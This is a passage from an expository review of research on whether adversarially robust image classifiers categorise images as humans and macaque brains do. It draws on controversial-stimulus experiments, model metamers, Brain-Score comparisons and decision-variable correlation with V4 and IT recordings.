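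To relate neural responses to perception, researchers could record from a large part of IT while monkeys identify attacked images. They would fit a linear readout to the responses to ordinary images, then check whether the responses to attacked images cross its boundary and whether the monkeys make the same mistakes. If the responses stay on the correct side, the arrangement of responses in IT protects recognition, as the geometric account predicts. If they cross but the monkeys still answer correctly, the protection must come from a different readout or from later processing.

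## Can a network be robust without seeing categories as people do?

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust without using any brain data. If robustness required the brain's arrangement of categories, the most robust of these networks should sort images much as people do.

In Bunzel's survey, robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 46.7% for 30 ImageNet networks at a perturbation budget of 4/255. At 8/255, it averaged 53.4% for 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 32.1% for 38 CIFAR-100 networks. An ordinary network scores close to zero at the same budgets.

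### Images that divide two networks

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether networks and people share the same categories, because any accurate network will agree with people on most of them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed using images that two networks classify differently. If network A should see class $a$ and network B should see class $b$, the simplest score for an image $x$ is

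$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only if both networks are confident in their conflicting answers. At least one of them must then be wrong, and people's answers can show which. Unlike an adversarial attack, this method doesn't need a limit on how much the image may change, because it doesn't assume that the correct answer stays the same.

Golan and colleagues tested nine models that recognise handwritten digits, using images made so that two models would classify them as different digits. When both were ordinary networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people. When one had been trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, the images showed traces of digits, and people tended to read them as that network did. A generative model predicted people's judgements best. Such a model learns what each digit looks like instead of only how to tell digits apart.

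Images generated by setting two robust networks against each other were also often unrecognisable. These images are weak evidence about category boundaries, because a classifier learns to tell lions from trucks but doesn't learn to reject images that show neither.

### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet categories. In each of up to 500 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm generated 22 inputs to BigGAN, scored the resulting pictures and moved towards the better ones. The search used no gradients, so hidden gradients couldn't distort its results.

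The study used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at 4/255, which form six pairs. For each pair of networks, it produced three pictures for every ordered combination of two classes out of eight, such as lion and race car, for a total of 1,008. All the pictures contained object-like forms, though some were hard to name. Each of the 60 online participants viewed 168 pictures with no time limit, chose between the two classes for each one, and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each picture.

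The last column below covers only the pictures that targeted the network in question:

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

All four networks agreed with people about half the time, as expected by chance. Ambiguous pictures alone don't explain this, since the majority answer of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. When participants felt certain, this figure rose to about 93%, while the networks' agreement with people stayed between 48.0% and 52.6%. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, matched people weakly, and the other two showed no significant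 match.

### What agreement at chance means

The four agreement figures had to average about 50%, because two networks disagree on each picture and every answer from a participant matches exactly one of them. The matches did not have to be evenly split, and one network could have had most of them.

Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They treated each network in turn as a model of human choice, added enough randomness to reproduce the disagreement among real participants, and generated simulated answers for the same pictures. The network used to generate the answers matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. The other three must have matched them about 38% of the time on average.

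So none of the four networks captures human categories much better than the others. But the figures don't measure how far all four are from people. Four networks could each match human judgement on 99% of possible pictures and still split the matches evenly on pictures chosen from the rest.

Pictures that targeted other networks give a better idea of the size of the gap. On these, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 further robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures:

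| Comparison on the same pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two participants | 81.3% |
| A participant and one of the 17 networks | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The 17 networks have therefore learned something about human categories, but their judgments would be very unusual for a person. The gap may be smaller for other images, since these were the pictures that best divided similarly trained networks. People may also have individual weaknesses that would show up if researchers could target pictures at one person.

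Agreement with people did not correlate significantly with the networks' robustness, measured by accuracy under PGD, or with their accuracy on unaltered images or their size. AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% among the 17 networks. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be close to 0.5 to reach significance, so a modest link remains possible.

### Boundaries far from any photograph

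Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limits of adversarial training, which controls a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around each training image. The generated pictures can lie far outside those regions.

This leaves a lot of freedom. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of at most about 6, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. On a straight line of 130 units in image space from a photograph of a lion to one of a race car, adversarial training fixes the answer for at most the first 6 units at each end and leaves at least 118 units in the middle unconstrained. One network could switch from lion to race car after 20 units and another after 110. Both would be fully robust around both photographs, but they would disagree along 90 of the 130 units.

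A larger budget leaves less room for disagreement. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, the boundary could lie anywhere in the middle 70 units, and with a budget of 65 it would have to lie exactly halfway. But people might switch from lion to race car at a different point, so even the greatest possible robustness, measured by pixel distance, would not guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do.

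Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might do better on images very unlike photographs, because they learn what each category looks like. Golan and colleagues' results with small images support this idea, but it still needs testing on ImageNet.

### Different images with the same response

A robust network can also differ from people by treating very different images as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with metamers, different images that evoke nearly the same responses in one layer of a network. To make one, they recorded a layer's responses to a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until its responses matched. Every later layer also responds in nearly the same way, so the network gives both images the same label. If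 people disregard the same differences as the network, they should still recognise the object in the metamer.

People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell to near chance on metamers made from the last layers of ordinary networks, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on repainted photographs to rely less on texture, which suggests that reliance on texture doesn't explain people's low accuracy.

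Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in every network design tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. But even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than photographs.

More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Something about adversarial training seems to make a network's responses more human-like, but the robustness it produces is a poor predictor of how much more human-like they become.

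Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, though neither had adversarial training. One blurs its responses before reducing their resolution, and the other is a VOne model. People recognised the first model's metamers much more easily. This comparison is less reliable than the one among adversarially trained networks, because the robustness of VOne models is in doubt.

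The results make sense because the two tests concern different sets of images. For a photograph $x$, let $H(x)$ be the images that people cannot tell apart from it, and $M(x)$ the images that evoke the same response in the network. Let $C_{\text{human}}(x)$ and $C_{\text{net}}(x)$ be the images that people and the network place in the same category as $x$. Then

$$\text{robustness: } H(x) \subseteq C_{\text{net}}(x), \qquad \text{recognisable metamers: } M(x) \subseteq C_{\text{human}}(x)$$

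Neither condition implies the other. In the two-map example, the robust network computes $2x_3$, so it gives the same response to every input with $x_3 = 0.5$, however unusual the other two coordinates are. This can happen because robustness only limits how much a small change to the input can alter the response, so a large change may not alter it at all.

### Robustness and similarity to the brain

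People's answers show only the outcome of recognition, so robust networks might still resemble the ventral stream in their internal responses. Hoak and colleagues later expanded their survey of this question to 144 networks and 105 tests from Brain-Score. The table gives the share of the variation in AutoAttack accuracy that each average score explains:

| Average score | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
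|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to neural recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on vision tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At the two smaller budgets, performance on vision tasks predicted robustness better than similarity to brains or behaviour did. At 1/255, none of the three averages was significantly related to robustness.

Responses to texture in V2 again predicted robustness better than the averages, as did a preference for shape over texture. Among so many tests, a few will predict robustness well by chance, but these two fit the feature-based account. The robust networks also had similar profiles across the 105 tests, while the fragile ones varied widely. Hoak and colleagues take this as a sign that particular kinds of similarity to human vision lead to robustness, but the profiles may instead be similar because the robust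 networks had similar training.

Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, used networks to predict the responses of V4 neurons in three macaques. They fitted the predictions using pictures of objects on natural backgrounds, then tested them on new pictures of the same kind and on synthetic abstract patterns. More robust networks predicted responses to the object pictures better, mainly because of differences in robustness to very small perturbations. Robustness did not correlate significantly with how well the networks predicted responses to the synthetic patterns.

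Even so, most adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 predicted responses to the synthetic patterns better than the ordinary version. Networks trained with intermediate budgets predicted them best, and larger budgets made the predictions worse. As with metamers, adversarial training helped somewhat, but similarity did not increase steadily with robustness.

#### Separating the same categories differently

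A network can predict many aspects of neural responses without using the same information as the brain to tell categories apart. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, therefore looked only at the direction that separates two categories. They fitted a flat boundary between the responses to two categories, such as cars and planes, and measured how far each picture's response was from the boundary and on which side. A car far on its own side is easier to tell from a plane than a car near the boundary. They then correlated these signed distances between two brains, two networks, or a brain and a network. They did this within each category, so that a pair doesn't get a high correlation merely because both tell cars from planes correctly.

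The pictures showed eight kinds of object, and the recordings came from 100 V4 and IT neurons in each of two macaques. After a correction for noise, the average correlations were:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 ordinary networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

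Adversarial training made networks of different designs more like one another but no more like the monkeys. On ordinary pictures of objects, robust networks seem to share an arrangement that differs from the monkeys'. Their low agreement on Reznik and colleagues' pictures is consistent with this, because those pictures were chosen because they divide such networks.

Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. The figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of animals, so the normal range among monkeys is unknown. The sample of neurons was also small, and the monkeys only looked at the pictures without having to sort them.

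Yet a flat boundary could classify the pictures from either monkey's recordings with over 90% accuracy. Two systems can both make categories separable and still differ in which cars they represent as most like planes.

### Human geometry or any separable geometry?

These results are a problem for the strong version of the geometric account, in which a robust network must arrange categories as people do. Networks such as Swin-L have become much more robust to small perturbations without drawing category boundaries where people do. Training on brain data may still be one of several ways to make a network robust.

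A network might still need to organise categories as people do to be as robust as a person. Swin-L fails on more than a third of images under attack, and the usual perturbation budget covers only a small part of the changes that people tolerate. If robustness meant matching people's answers after any change that doesn't alter those answers, a robust network would need human category boundaries by definition.

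The weaker version of the account requires only that categories stay separable, in whatever arrangement. The results on controversial pictures, metamers and brain similarity don't contradict it. But once the manifolds include responses to attacked images, this version is true almost by definition.

It remains open whether the geometry of responses to ordinary photographs predicts robustness. Researchers could investigate this by measuring manifold capacity, radius and dimension on unaltered images in all 21 networks that Reznik and colleagues tested. If these measures predicted robust accuracy among networks that agree equally well with people, separable geometry would matter even when it isn't humanlike. But some networks with collapsed classes are fragile, which gives reason to doubt that capacity alone would be enough, so researchers should also measure how much each network amplifies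 small changes to an image.
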